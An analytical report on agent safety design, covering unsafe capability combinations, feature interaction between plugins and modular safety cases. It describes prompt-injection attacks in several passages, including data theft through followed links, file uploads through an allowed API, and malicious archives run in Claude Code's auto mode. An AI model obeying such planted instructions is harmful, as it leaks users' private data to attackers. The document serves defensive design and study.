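| *r*, *o* | Nothing | No |
| *t*, *o* | *h* | No |
| *r*, *t*, *o* | *h*, *c*, *f* | Yes |

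Both departments could have had a competent review. One reviewer added *t* to the configuration that the company first assured, the other added *o* to that same configuration, and neither found a route to a theft. Each was right about the combination they checked, but the second reviewer should have started from the configuration in use that day.

The set {*r*, *t*, *o*} is a minimal unsafe set, meaning it is unsafe but removing any one member makes it safe. A configuration is unsafe exactly when it contains a minimal unsafe set, so a list of these sets can serve as a checklist for new connectors.

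To check whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set, compute the closure of the set, then the closure of what remains when each member is removed in turn. The paper that introduced the framework classifies this check as coNP-complete, which would put it among problems that probably have no fast general solution. That can't be right unless P equals NP, because these few closures can be computed quickly. Listing every minimal unsafe set can take very long, since twenty capabilities can have up to 184,756 of them.

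People can assemble such a set without noticing. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer support system, all for everyday work. An instruction planted in any one of them could then extract data from the others. Of the 1,360 MCP servers examined in *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), 370 (27.2%) had at least one tool that could be used in this kind of attack. That figure doesn't measure how often people combine such tools dangerously.

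### How often tasks need several things at once

The March 2026 paper also measured how often rules with several conditions occur. Of 900 recorded agent runs (trajectories) from two public benchmarks of multi-tool tasks, 42.6% had at least one step that needed two or more capabilities together (95% confidence interval: 39.4% to 45.8%).

This measures how tasks are structured, not whether they are dangerous. Booking a hotel, for example, may require both a date from a calendar and a price from a search, which is a conjunctive dependency but a harmless one. None of the 900 runs had to involve a forbidden outcome to be counted.

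The share was 47.4% on ToolBench and 36.5% on TaskBench, so the average depends on how much each benchmark contributes. A program inferred the dependencies for ToolBench, and the interval doesn't account for that program's mistakes. Planned repeats on two more benchmarks had no results yet. The figure still supports the view that rules with several conditions are common, so a company shouldn't assume that separate checks are enough for its own assistant.

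### What the calculation takes for granted

Somebody has to know the rules in advance, and even vendors miss some. Anthropic let Claude's web-fetching tool open only addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned, to stop attackers from stealing data by getting Claude to write it into an address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul exploited this gap with a site that asked Claude to find the user's profile by following links letter by letter. The sequence of links revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

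A permitted address can also be an outbound channel. By default, Anthropic's Cowork agent could contact only listed sites, but the list included Anthropic's own API. The security firm Prompt Armor wrote an attack that supplied the attacker's access key and told the agent to upload files to the API, where the attacker could collect them. A reviewer who trusted the list would have left *o* out of the starting set and wrongly found the closure safe.

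The rules can add capabilities but can't express "unless a safeguard is present", so the calculation, taken literally, treats removing any tool as harmless. That would be wrong for the battery agent whose software skips a safety check when the simulator is missing. An engineer can fix this by listing "acts without a simulator check" as a separate capability, but only if they anticipate the problem.

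Capabilities in the closure also never expire, although real ones can. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a monitor that withdraws chosen tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted content and restores them only in a new session. With this monitor, the document assistant could post on the forum and then read a supplier's email, but it could not read the email and then post in the same session. Because the closure ignores order, it would still report a possible theft. This error is cautious, but it could lead a company to reject a workable design.

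A reviewer who computes the closure one session at a time can miss an unsafe combination created through shared memory. Suppose a session with posting switched off reads a supplier's email and saves a hidden instruction from it as a note. A later session that can read the note and post has all three capabilities, even with email switched off. The calculation has to cover everything that shares a memory or passes text along, including sub-agents.

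Finally, unlike a rule, which either fires or doesn't, a model follows a planted instruction only some of the time. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so a low success rate slowed the attackers but didn't stop them.

Rule 1 fires less often with newer models. The Decoder reported that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 tries 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. In another test, which Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in Claude Code's auto mode. Even if the attempts were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% at 95% confidence.

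The attempts also came from a fixed set of 72 scenarios, and a new attack can succeed much more often. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack that Johann Rehberger says works 80% of the time. It gets the agent to unpack an archive and run code that looks harmless but loads a malicious file from the archive. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful code. So a company that wants to leave rule 1 out of its calculation needs evidence from attackers who can adapt, and it should revisit that evidence often.

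### Two rules that forbid combinations

Few companies will draw up a hypergraph, but two simpler rules have become popular. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. These are *r*, *t* and *o*, so the trifecta is one minimal unsafe set. A single integration can contain all three. For example, GitHub's MCP server could read public issues filed by an attacker, open private code repositories and publish their contents.

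Willison advises removing one of the three, usually the outbound channel, because an assistant without private data or outside text is often of little use. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which arrived in June 2026, does this by limiting outbound network requests. OpenAI acknowledges that planted text can still distort an answer.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session:

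- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as human approval. An agent may also switch from one pair to another, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems.

The main difference is the addition of "change state". The trifecta is about stolen data, so it doesn't cover a hidden instruction that makes an agent delete records. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition but objected to Meta's diagram marking every pair as "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and changes things can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only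 things that don't matter. Meta then relabelled the pairs "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's answer is consistent, but the rule then depends on how broadly a company interprets "sensitive". If the company counts only its confidential documents as sensitive, it will approve an assistant that reads outside invitations and deletes calendar events. In the safety case for the document assistant, a calendar event is a record, so combining those two abilities would already violate the safety case's claim.

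Neither rule covers harm that occurs without an attacker. An assistant with *r* and *o* may post a confidential price list on the forum by mistake. To cover this, the company would add a rule from *r* and *o* to an accidental leak, which would make the pair a minimal unsafe set. Meta lists agents' mistakes and misinformation in an answer among the risks its rule does not address. The planted note that keeps an unchecked supplier off a list is an example of misinformation, and it needs no outbound channel.

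Meta's exception for supervised agents is the weakest part of the rule, because people often approve harmful actions. Meta itself notes that the design can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning.

Still, both rules are useful as a first screen because anyone can apply them without a list of minimal unsafe sets. They also rightly direct attention to the whole session. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol argue that risk should be assessed at that level because users routinely mix tools from several servers, and that whether a tool for searching emails is safe depends on what else the agent has.

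Software can do part of this check. Invariant Labs (2025), a security company, released a scanner that labels each tool by how far its content can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out. The scanner then searches for dangerous sequences of tools. This search is close to the closure calculation, and its results depend on the labels in the same way. If the forum connector is labelled as internal, the scanner will miss the route by which data can leave.

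## Feature interaction in telephone software and in AI plugins

Connectors can also interfere with each other without an attack or a document leak. One connector may change what another does, or lead the model to use the wrong one. Telephone engineers have worked on this kind of problem since the early 1980s, and some of their remedies are worth copying.

*FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) defines a feature as an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose. Call waiting, voice mail and call forwarding are features that extend the basic service of connecting two phones. A feature interaction is any way in which one or more features modify or influence another in defining how the whole system behaves. Different developers usually add features at different times and test them in isolation (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002, *Feature Interaction*), and the same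 is true of AI plugins.

### Three examples

Suppose Alice subscribes to call waiting, which beeps when a second call comes in, and to forward-when-busy, which sends calls to another number while she is talking. She is on the phone to Bob when Carol rings. Both features respond to the same event, a call arriving at a busy line. If the network forwards the call, Alice hears no beep, and if she hears the beep and answers, the call isn't forwarded. Each feature works alone, but no repair to either one would let both handle the same call, so somebody has to decide which takes priority.

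The second example, also from Calder and colleagues, involves several people. Suppose a parent sets the home phone to block outgoing calls to Carol.

1. A child dials Bob.
2. The screening feature checks Bob's number against its list and allows the call.
3. Bob is busy, and his phone forwards calls to Carol.
4. Carol answers.

The parent wanted to stop people from reaching Carol, but the screening feature, working as designed, only stopped them from dialling her number. In safety case terms, an access premise failed because of a setting on someone else's phone that the parent could not see.

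Zave's email example is similar. Bob writes to Alice through a remailer, a service that gives him an anonymous address and forwards her messages to his real one.

1. Bob goes on holiday and switches on an automatic reply at his real address.
2. Alice writes to the anonymous address.
3. The remailer forwards her message to Bob's real address and leaves her as the sender.
4. The automatic reply goes straight from Bob's real address to Alice, who learns who he is.

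The company's assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose employees answer customers on the public forum under a shared name, and the forum emails each customer's follow-up question to the employee who wrote the answer. If an out-of-office plugin replies to that email, the customer learns the employee's name.

### Interactions that people want

Some interactions are useful, and Zave complains that most of the literature treats them all as bad. For example, a subscriber may have several features for handling busy lines and give each one a priority. The system then applies only the highest-priority feature and ignores the others, even though, by their own descriptions, they should also act. The subscriber wants this interaction, and it also lets engineers add a new feature without rewriting the conditions for the old ones.

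Some features exist only to interfere with others. Bredereke (2004), in *On Feature Orientation and on Requirements Encapsulation Using Families of Requirements*, describes one that stops another feature from displaying the caller's number. Many AI safeguards do the same. For example, a plugin that blocks confidential text is useful only because it interferes with an email connector. So a company has to decide which interactions it wants and test that they occur, rather than try to eliminate them all.

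### How quickly the combinations grow

With *n* features there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. Fifty features make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. If each check took ten minutes, checking all the pairs would take about 204 hours and checking all the triples about 3,267 hours.

Atlee (2015) says in *Feature Modularity*, a talk on the history of the field, that a telephone system has over 1,000 features. That makes about half a million pairs, and a pair can interact in more than one way. Atlee's chart of results from a contest for tools that find interactions covers 12 features and shows up to seven interactions between a single pair.

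### What telephone engineers tried

Calder and colleagues reviewed three responses to feature interaction. The first was to improve the design process, mainly by filtering. A filter uses rough descriptions of the features to discard combinations that are unlikely to interact, so that engineers can study the rest closely. It might discard the combination of customised ringing and call logging, because one changes a sound and the other writes a record. Researchers in this group agreed on filtering more often than on any other approach, and a few tried it at industrial scale. Bellcore, a telephone research company, and a European project designed whole development processes with stages for finding interactions, but the papers about them reported no experimental results.

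The second response was formal detection before release. Write *F* ⊨ *φ* to mean that feature *F* satisfies property *φ*. Engineers first show that *F₁* ⊨ *φ₁* and *F₂* ⊨ *φ₂*. They then ask whether

*F₁* ⊕ *F₂* ⊨ *φ₁* ∧ *φ₂*,

where ⊕ joins the features and ∧ means "and". If the answer is no, the features interact. For Alice's phone, *φ₁* could be "a second caller always causes a beep that she can answer", and *φ₂* could be "a second caller always goes to the other number". The combined system can't satisfy both.

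Braithwaite and Atlee (1994), in *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, described each feature in a table that listed its response to every input in every state. Their algorithms compared the tables to find conflicts, such as two features that try to control the same call or use the same equipment. They aimed to find interactions before anyone wrote the code.

Formal methods forced engineers to write down assumptions that had been ambiguous. But the number of possible states grew so quickly that only a few methods could check them all, and most researchers tested their methods on interactions they already knew about. However, entrants in two contests found unexpected interactions, and two researchers used a formal tool to verify parts of a commercial telephone server.

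More fundamentally, a new feature usually changes the existing service as well as adding to it. Call forwarding, for example, creates calls to a new number and prevents calls to the number that the caller dialled, so a property that held before may fail afterwards. Atlee quotes Zave's remark from 2001 that she could not think of one interesting statement that would be true of a telephone network with all its features. A safety premise about a whole system is therefore risky unless it lists the features it covers.

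The third response was to resolve interactions at run time. In one design, a feature manager monitors the events in a call and treats it as an interaction when more than one feature tries to handle the same event. It tries the possible resolutions, undoes them, and picks one by a fixed order of precedence. In another, the features negotiate by exchanging proposals.

Run-time methods can handle features that nobody knew about in advance, which matters when competing suppliers keep their designs secret. But the run-time manager often has too little information to choose well, and many systems therefore simply ended the call. Calder and colleagues found only two apparent industrial implementations and concluded that the problem remained unsolved, although researchers understood it much better than before.

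### Distributed Feature Composition

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave took a different approach with Distributed Feature Composition (DFC), conceived in 1996. DFC restricts how engineers may join features, so whole classes of conflict can't occur. Each feature is a separate program, and the network lines up the programs that each call needs. Signals travel along the line, and each feature can pass a signal on, change it or absorb it.

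Suppose call waiting is first to receive the signal that Alice's phone is busy. It absorbs the signal and beeps, so the signal never reaches forward-when-busy. If forward-when-busy comes first, it sends the call to the other number and Alice hears nothing. The two features never react at once, and neither programmer needs to know about the other's feature. The weakness, as Atlee points out, is that the resolution is implicit. An engineer who reads the two programs can't tell which feature will take effect without also knowing the order.

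Ordering the features isn't enough to resolve the screening and remailer examples, in which one feature changes an address that another relies on. *About Feature Interaction*, an annotated list of research papers, describes later work by Zave that added shared conventions for features that change addresses.

DFC has had more industrial use than most of the alternatives. According to *Distributed Feature Composition*, the project's own history, the team delivered 11 advanced features in two months for a trial of CallVantage, AT&T's first public internet telephone service, which later served 100,000 customers. The team also used DFC to build AT&T's internal teleconferencing service, and a Java standard for internet telephony incorporates it. This is good evidence that engineers can build large services with DFC, but weaker evidence that DFC prevents bad interactions, because the history includes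 no count of them or comparison with another design.

### The same causes in AI plugins

Three recent sources document clashes between non-malicious plugins. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* surveyed 1,470 MCP servers in 2025. Microsoft's *How to diagnose conflicts between AI agent extensions* (2026) is a practical guide for people who write extensions for coding agents. In *SkillFusion* (2026), Huang, Zhao and colleagues studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

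Zave lists eight common causes of feature interaction, and each has a counterpart in these sources. The matching is approximate because Zave gives the causes and examples separately.

| Cause | Telephone example | AI plugin example |
|---|---|---|
| One feature makes an exception to a more general one | "Quiet time" turns away a caller whose calls the subscriber had chosen to forward | One spreadsheet skill recommends an outside code library for editing, while another allows only standard libraries for audits |
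| People have conflicting goals | The parent blocks calls to Carol, and Bob forwards calls to her | A supplier's tool description prescribes version 3 of a software kit, while the team's instructions require version 2 |
| Several features can treat the same condition | Call waiting and forward-when-busy | Three skills all respond to a request to "deploy" |
| One feature fills a role that another refers to | A call to a sales group goes to Bob, whose personal voice mail answers | An agent changes "the current branch" of a code project in the browser, but the terminal stays on the old one |
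| A protocol for two parties serves several | A conference feature absorbs the key tones that a travel agency's phone menu needs | Tool names are unique on each server but clash when an assistant connects to several |
| Technology changes | Call waiting, designed for voice, also interrupts the video on a video call | A tool's output fits in one model's context window but not in another's |
| Features compete for a resource | Two people's automatic redial features keep calling at the same moment, and both fail | Tool descriptions fill the context window, so the scaffold shortens or drops some of them |
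| One signal has several meanings | The "#" key both ends a calling-card call and confirms a voice mail passcode | A server returns an error message as an ordinary result |

Name clashes are common. Microsoft Research found them among 775 tools, and 32 different servers had a tool called "search". At the time, MCP had no formal way to separate the names used by different servers. OpenAI's agent software reported an error when two names clashed, while Claude Code added a unique prefix to each name. A prefix lets the software call the right tool once the model has chosen one, but it doesn't help the model choose between similar names such as "web_search" and "search_web".

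Plugins share a context window, a resource with no real equivalent in telephone networks. Half of the tools in the survey returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one returned an average of 557,766, more than GPT-5's context window can hold. Output that long can push out the instructions that another plugin depends on, even if the two plugins have nothing else in common.

Some problems, such as a signal with two meanings, were easier to fix in telephone software than in AI plugins. Bredereke recounts that Bell Canada solved the "#" clash by making callers hold the key for at least two seconds to end a call. MCP already has a separate signal for errors, but many servers don't use it. Of 5,983 tool results that were not marked as errors, a model classified 3,536 (59%) as containing an error. An agent that mistakes an error for a result may tell an employee that no supplier needs a security check when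 the search failed.

### How much the clashes matter

Huang and colleagues measured the effect on 164 programming tasks, using artificial skills that they wrote for the purpose. They ran every condition 20 times:

| Instructions given to the agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One skill | 82.3% |
| Competing preferences, such as short code and long comments | 77.6% |
| Repeated instructions | 75.8% |
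| Incompatible instructions | 71.6% |
| All three problems together | 63.1% |

Repeated instructions reduced performance more than competing preferences did. Because repeated instructions don't contradict each other, a reviewer who looked only for contradictions would miss them. With four skills, success also fell from 70.6% to 27.9% as the number of instructions rose from 20 to 140.

These scores measure the ability to write correct code, and the researchers note that safety needs its own assessment. The scores are still relevant to the document assistant, because making more mistakes while editing makes it more likely to alter a record wrongly.

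It is less clear how much of the damage comes from length alone. Microsoft emphasises the space each extension takes up, while *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) attributes most of the efficiency loss from skills to excessive procedure, not just longer prompts. If that is right, a larger context window won't solve the problem.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Others have made this comparison. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) applies it to systems built from several machine-learned models, and the tianpan.co blog post *Feature Interaction Failures in AI Systems* (2026) applies it to AI products. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines a related question, whether individually safe skills can be unsafe together.

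The first difference is that telephone features had specified behaviour, so engineers could check whether call waiting did what it should. Kästner and colleagues use a system that writes captions for photographs to show what happens without a specification. One model lists the objects in the picture, a second writes possible sentences, and a third picks the best. For one photograph the system produced "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although there was no computer. When researchers corrected the list of objects, the caption got worse. It now included a person the first model had never reported, and no single part of the system was clearly at fault.

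Kästner and colleagues consider this a difference of degree, since most ordinary software has only informal specifications. That seems right for a plugin's code, because the supplier can state which records the plugin edits. The argument is less convincing for the model's choice between plugins, because nobody can write down the correct choice for every request an employee might make.

Telephone systems also combined features by a known rule. In DFC, the order of the features determines which one acts. With plugins, a model reads all the descriptions as text and chooses among them. Microsoft warns that this choice depends on wording and position and may change from one run to the next, so ⊕ is no longer a fixed operation. Testing two plugins together gives a success rate instead of a yes or no, and the rate may change when the developer updates the model.

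This also makes filtering less reliable. A telephone engineer could reasonably rule out an interaction between two features that shared no events, signals or equipment, but all plugins in a prompt share the model's attention. Microsoft reports that an extension that improved results by itself could make them worse when just one other extension was present. The article gives no figures, so it is hard to know how often this happens, but a company can't rule out an interaction between two plugins just because they do different jobs.

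Stopping also causes more problems with an agent than with a telephone network. If the network ends a call, the caller can dial again, but an agent that stops halfway may have moved a meeting without telling the people due to attend.

The methods for finding feature interactions in telephone software assumed that suppliers described their features honestly, even though they were competitors. A hostile plugin author, however, can deliberately choose a name that clashes with another plugin's.

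Unlike a fixed rule, a model might be able to take into account why people forwarded their calls. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, her calls should go on to Carol. But if Bob is on holiday and Alice is borrowing his office, her calls should ring at his desk. A model with access to their calendars might work out which case applies. It might also get it wrong, so a company would still want a fixed rule wherever a mistake could be serious.

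### Lessons for testing and design

The formal test for feature interaction is still a good guide to what a company should check when it adds a plugin. The company should test that the system still meets its existing requirements as well as the new one. If the document assistant gets a calendar plugin, for example, testers should check that the assistant still searches the right documents and still asks for approval before sending a message.

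Microsoft recommends starting with no extensions, adding one at a time and measuring the results at each step. If the results get worse, testers remove the other extensions one by one to find the cause. For ten extensions, this takes 11 configurations plus a few more for each problem, compared with 1,024 possible combinations. Each configuration needs several runs because the model's choices vary. Employees who can switch extensions off individually may still create a combination that nobody has tested.

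DFC's main lesson is to let ordinary software decide the order whenever possible. The scaffold can send every outgoing message through the same check, whichever plugin wrote it. The screening feature failed because it checked a number that the network later replaced, so this check should come last, after every plugin that might change the recipient. Even then, it can't detect forwarding outside the company.

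Suppliers should also describe more than the format of a tool's inputs. Calder and colleagues warned in 2002 that standard formats between components don't prevent feature interactions, because engineers also need to know what the components do. An MCP input format can show that a calendar tool needs a date, but not that the tool emails everyone invited. Microsoft Research suggests that suppliers publish a card for each server listing the models and software they tested it with and any known incompatibilities.

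Companies can resolve some conflicts before employees use the plugins. Huang and colleagues built a program that splits skills into separate instructions, records when each one applies, and looks for conflicts. It then merges the skills, for instance by making the two spreadsheet skills apply at different stages of the work. With 140 instructions, agents solved 70.8% of the programming tasks using the merged skill, compared with 27.9% without merging.

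The program has to choose which pairs of instructions to compare, just as telephone engineers did. People checked 300 pairs, of which 60 were incompatible:

| Method | Conflicts found, out of 60 | False alarms | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare only instructions of the same type that apply in the same situations | 36 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Also compare uncertain or similar pairs | 50 | 9 | 1.8 |
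| Compare every pair | 55 | 24 | 7.6 |

Comparing every pair found the most conflicts but produced worse merged skills than the middle method, probably because the program changed useful instructions to resolve conflicts that did not exist. The middle method is a sensible choice for improving an assistant's work, but it missed ten of the 60 conflicts, so a company could not use a clean result as its only evidence that two plugins are safe together.

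## Modular safety arguments and the contracts between modules

Each time a company adds a connector, it has to test the new combination and update its safety case. The company would save a lot of work by showing which parts of the argument the connector doesn't affect. Avionics engineers were working on this problem by 2001, because aircraft makers had begun to run many functions on one computer.

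### Why shared computers made safety cases expensive

On a traditional airliner, the autopilot, the flight management system and other functions each have their own computer. As Rushby explains in *Modular Certification* (2001), this separation stops faults from spreading and lets engineers argue for the safety of each function almost independently. It also duplicates hardware and limits how closely functions can work together. Integrated modular avionics puts several functions on a shared, fault-tolerant computer, so engineers can add a function or move one to another processor without installing a new computer.

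A conventional safety case covers one fixed configuration. If each of six functions can run on any of three processors, there are 3⁶ = 729 configurations, and a seventh function raises the number to 2,187. In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, Kelly (2001) considered arguing for every configuration, which is too expensive in all but the smallest systems, and arguing for only one, which means writing a new safety case after every change and wastes the flexibility that made shared computers attractive.

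Kelly instead proposed dividing the safety case the way the system is divided. An argument module is a self-contained part of a safety case with a declared interface. If engineers replace one module and its interface still holds, they can keep the others.

### The interface and the contract table

A module's interface has seven items:

1. The claims that the module supports.
2. The evidence it presents.
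3. The context it defines, such as operating conditions.
4. Claims that it needs some other module to support.
5. Claims in a named module that it relies on.
6. Evidence in a named module that it relies on.
7. Context in a named module that it relies on.

For example, a software module may depend on the claim that the input sensors are reliable. Because this claim is about hardware, the software engineers list it under item 4 and leave it for somebody else to support. If they already know that the hardware module supports the claim that a safety interlock works, they list that claim under item 5. In GSN, they draw it as an "away goal", a rectangle with the other module's name at the bottom.

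The interface includes evidence and context because two sound modules can still be incompatible. In one of Kelly's examples, one argument holds from 10 to 20°C and another from 20 to 30°C, so both hold only if the system stays at exactly 20°C. Undeclared context can be disastrous, as when an Ariane 5 rocket exploded in June 1996 because of a fault in software reused from Ariane 4, in a function that the new rocket didn't need.

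To join two modules, an engineer matches the claims that one needs with the claims that the other supports, then checks that the modules' evidence and context are consistent and that every cross-reference leads to something that exists. A safety case contract records the result. Kelly's version is a table of the modules, the matched claims, the context and evidence judged consistent, and the resolved cross-references. After a change, engineers check the contract before they reopen anything else.

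Kelly also advises engineers to have these claims state the result rather than how it is achieved. If the company buys a different processor, it can still use the claim "No program can overwrite another's memory", but not one that names the memory chip.

### The argument that functions are independent

Splitting a safety argument into modules doesn't stop the parts of the system from affecting one another. Bate and Kelly (2003), in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, warn against confusing modular reasoning with modular behaviour. Programs on a shared computer can interfere with each other by taking processor time, overwriting memory or disrupting a device that both use.

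Kelly therefore gives interactions a module of their own. Engineers have to examine intended interactions, such as one program sending another a reading, for each configuration. A separate supporting module covers unintended interactions, such as one program overwriting another's memory. Ideally, engineers write that module once for the whole platform, showing that the hardware keeps memory areas apart and that the scheduler gives each program its share of time. In *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, Kelly calls this a "backplane" argument, after the board that connects a computer's parts.

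Bates, Bate and colleagues, in *Safety case architectures to complement a contract-based approach to designing safe systems*, compared two layouts of the safety case for a system that releases missiles and fuel tanks from an aircraft. If each module contains the argument for its own interactions, it has to refer to many of the others. If a separate module covers interactions, the others can each rely on its single claim that all hazardous interactions are safe. For ten modules, this could reduce the number of links from 45 to ten.

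In Kelly's worked example, adding an application requires one new module and updates to two existing ones, while the other 12 stay unchanged if the interfaces hold. Changing how the computer manages memory could affect nearly every module, because it may open new routes between all the applications. Kelly worked out these effects on paper, so the example doesn't show how much effort the method saves in practice.

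### What the avionics companies found hard

The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium that included BAE Systems and General Dynamics, tried the method on an aircraft system in 2006 with funding from the UK Ministry of Defence. In *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues describe several difficulties.

The contract table caused the most trouble. Engineers weren't sure what it should cover, and it had no place for the reasoning from one claim to another. It was also separate from the GSN diagram, so readers of the diagram couldn't see the links.

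Engineers also had to decide which claims to make public, meaning available to other modules. Having more public claims makes a module easier to reuse, but it also makes it harder to work out what a change affects.

Matching contexts was even harder. The platform's module might refer to operating system modes that the applications module's team had never heard of. Fenn and colleagues concluded that contexts from independent teams will almost never match, so they required only that the supporting claim satisfy the needed claim within the needed claim's context, and that all the context can be true at once.

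The group replaced the table with a contract module, which is a small GSN argument. In the published example, the applications module depends on a claim that the architecture prevents undesired communication between applications. The contract module connects this to a claim about partitioning, with a strategy and a justification in between. It also includes the relevant context, such as a limit from lower in the architecture module that restricts the argument to partitions *p* and *q*. Anyone who puts an application in a third partition can therefore see that the claim doesn't cover it.

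The group was still trying out the new form when it published the paper, and said that judging whether contexts are compatible needed further work. According to Rushby's slides *Compositional Certification*, no stringent certification regime he knew of endorsed the approach, and the US aviation regulator certified only whole aeroplanes, engines and propellers.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Contracts between modules rest on a rule from computer science. Write ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*G*⟩ to mean that module *M* delivers guarantee *G* whenever its surroundings satisfy assumption *A*. Then:

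if ⟨*A*⟩ *M₁* ⟨*G*⟩, and *M₂* always delivers *A*, then *M₁* and *M₂* together deliver *G*.

Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) gives a small numerical example. Component A assumes an input below 20 and guarantees an output below twice its input. Component B makes the same assumption and guarantees an output below its input plus 15. Component C adds two numbers. The whole system assumes an input below 10 and must keep its output below 50.

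Suppose A and B both receive the system's input and pass their outputs to C, which adds them. A's output is below 20 and B's is below 25, so the total is below 45. An engineer can rewrite the code of A or B freely as long as its guarantee holds. If a new version of B guarantees only that its output is below the input plus 20, it breaks the old contract, but the total is still below 50. When a contract breaks, somebody has to redo the sum, but the system may still be safe.

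The rule is harder to apply when two modules depend on each other, as an engine controller and a thrust reverser do. Rushby warns that the reasoning is then circular and can be unsound. If each module is guaranteed to work correctly only when the other does, both can fail without violating either guarantee. One solution is to reason forward in time. If both modules work correctly at the start, and each works correctly at the next step whenever the other has done so up to that point, neither can be the first to fail.

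Certification also has to cover failures, whose effects may spread outside the official interfaces. In Rushby's example, Concorde's tyres normally interacted with the aircraft through weight and heat, but a disintegrating tyre pierced a fuel tank. Rushby therefore asks for partitioning, so that a failed component can harm others only by sending bad data or doing its own job badly. Each component also needs fallback guarantees for when the components it interacts with fail, and one component's switch to a fallback must not force the next into a worse one.

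A change stays inside one module under three conditions:

- The module still delivers all its guarantees, including the fallback ones, and needs nothing new from other modules.
- Its new evidence and context can be true at the same time as everyone else's.
- The change opens no route between modules that the independence argument fails to cover.

Engineers can check the first two against the contract. The last is easier to miss, because a new route may not appear in any contract.

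### A contract for the document assistant

Suppose the company adds a connector that lets its document assistant read employees' calendars but not edit them. It divides the safety case into a model module, a connector module and a platform module, and writes this contract:

| Claim needed | Needed by | Supporting claim | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: Calendar results resemble those in the model's tests | Model module | Each result contains only event titles, times and names, in at most 2,000 characters | Connector module |
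| C2: No request from the model can change a record or send anything out of the company | Model module | The platform's software blocks every call except document search and calendar reading | Platform module |
| C3: The connector cannot edit the calendar, even if its code is faulty | Connector module | The connector's login allows only reading, and it can reach no server except the company's calendar | Platform module |

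The shared context is that outsiders can send invitations, the assistant has no memory between sessions, and the model version and tool descriptions are the ones the testers used. The shared evidence includes tests in which event titles contained hostile instructions, and a record of attempted calendar edits that the platform blocked. P2 is false once outsiders can write event titles, so the model module relies on the tests instead of P2.

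The platform module is designed to need nothing from the other two. Rushby's *Compositional Assurance* describes platforms that guarantee some properties of the whole system without the components' cooperation, even if a component is malicious. C2 should hold even if an attacker controls the model's requests.

Now suppose the supplier rewrites the connector so that it fetches events in batches. The company runs the old and new versions on a set of saved calendars and gets identical results. It also confirms that the tool's description hasn't changed, since the model reads it. C1 still holds, and C2 and C3 never depended on the connector's code. The company updates the evidence in the connector module and leaves the other two modules unchanged.

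In the next version, the connector also returns each event's notes. These can be pages long, and an outsider who sends an invitation can write them, so an attacker has much more room than in a title. The supporting claim for C1 is now false, so the company has to repeat the model's tests with hostile notes. The contract hasn't kept the change within one module, but the company can use it to find what to recheck. C2 and C3 still hold, so a planted instruction can distort an answer but can't make the assistant send a document out.

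Switching on the AI system's memory would resemble Kelly's change to how a computer manages memory. Text from any tool could then reach later sessions, so the company would have to reopen the shared context and every claim that depends on it.

### The prompt that all tools share

The main objection to using this method for AI assistants concerns independence. Suppose the company adds a staff phone directory, which is also internal and read-only. The platform's engineers permit one more kind of call and show that it changes nothing and sends nothing out. If this were an aircraft system, the independence argument might then let them keep the calendar connector's existing test results.

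They have no such argument for the assistant, because its tools share one prompt and an entry in the directory can affect what the model does with a calendar event. The prompt works like a shared memory that every tool can write to, and no hardware keeps the tools apart. Lee and colleagues likewise say that nobody can assess an AI system's safety properties separately from its prompts, its tool interfaces and how its users work.

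Kelly's report describes a similar problem from a European railway standard. A failed processor can "babble" over a shared data connection and disturb another processor that is supposed to receive data from it. Engineers can't prevent this unintended interaction by simply removing the connection, because the connection is intended. Similarly, the platform can't cut the model off from tool results, because the assistant needs them.

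The objection is strong against claims about how the model behaves, but much weaker against claims that hold whatever the model does. The directory casts doubt on the test results in the model module, even though C1 is still true, but it gives no reason to doubt C3 or the blocking software behind C2.

The company could measure independence. Kelly suggests making the safety argument for a "blueprint", a class of configurations, instead of for one configuration at a time. The company's blueprint might allow up to five internal, read-only connectors with short results. Testers would try combinations within those limits, including the ones they expect to be hardest. The company could then add a permitted connector without starting again. The evidence would be statistical, so weaker than a proof that two programs can't reach each other's memory.

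Alternatively, the company could give each connector its own copy of the model and let that copy pass on only a date or a phone number. Like the old arrangement of one computer per function, this costs more and lets the parts do less together. A trick that works on one copy would also probably work on another, although the hostile text itself couldn't spread between them.

### Relying on guards instead of the model

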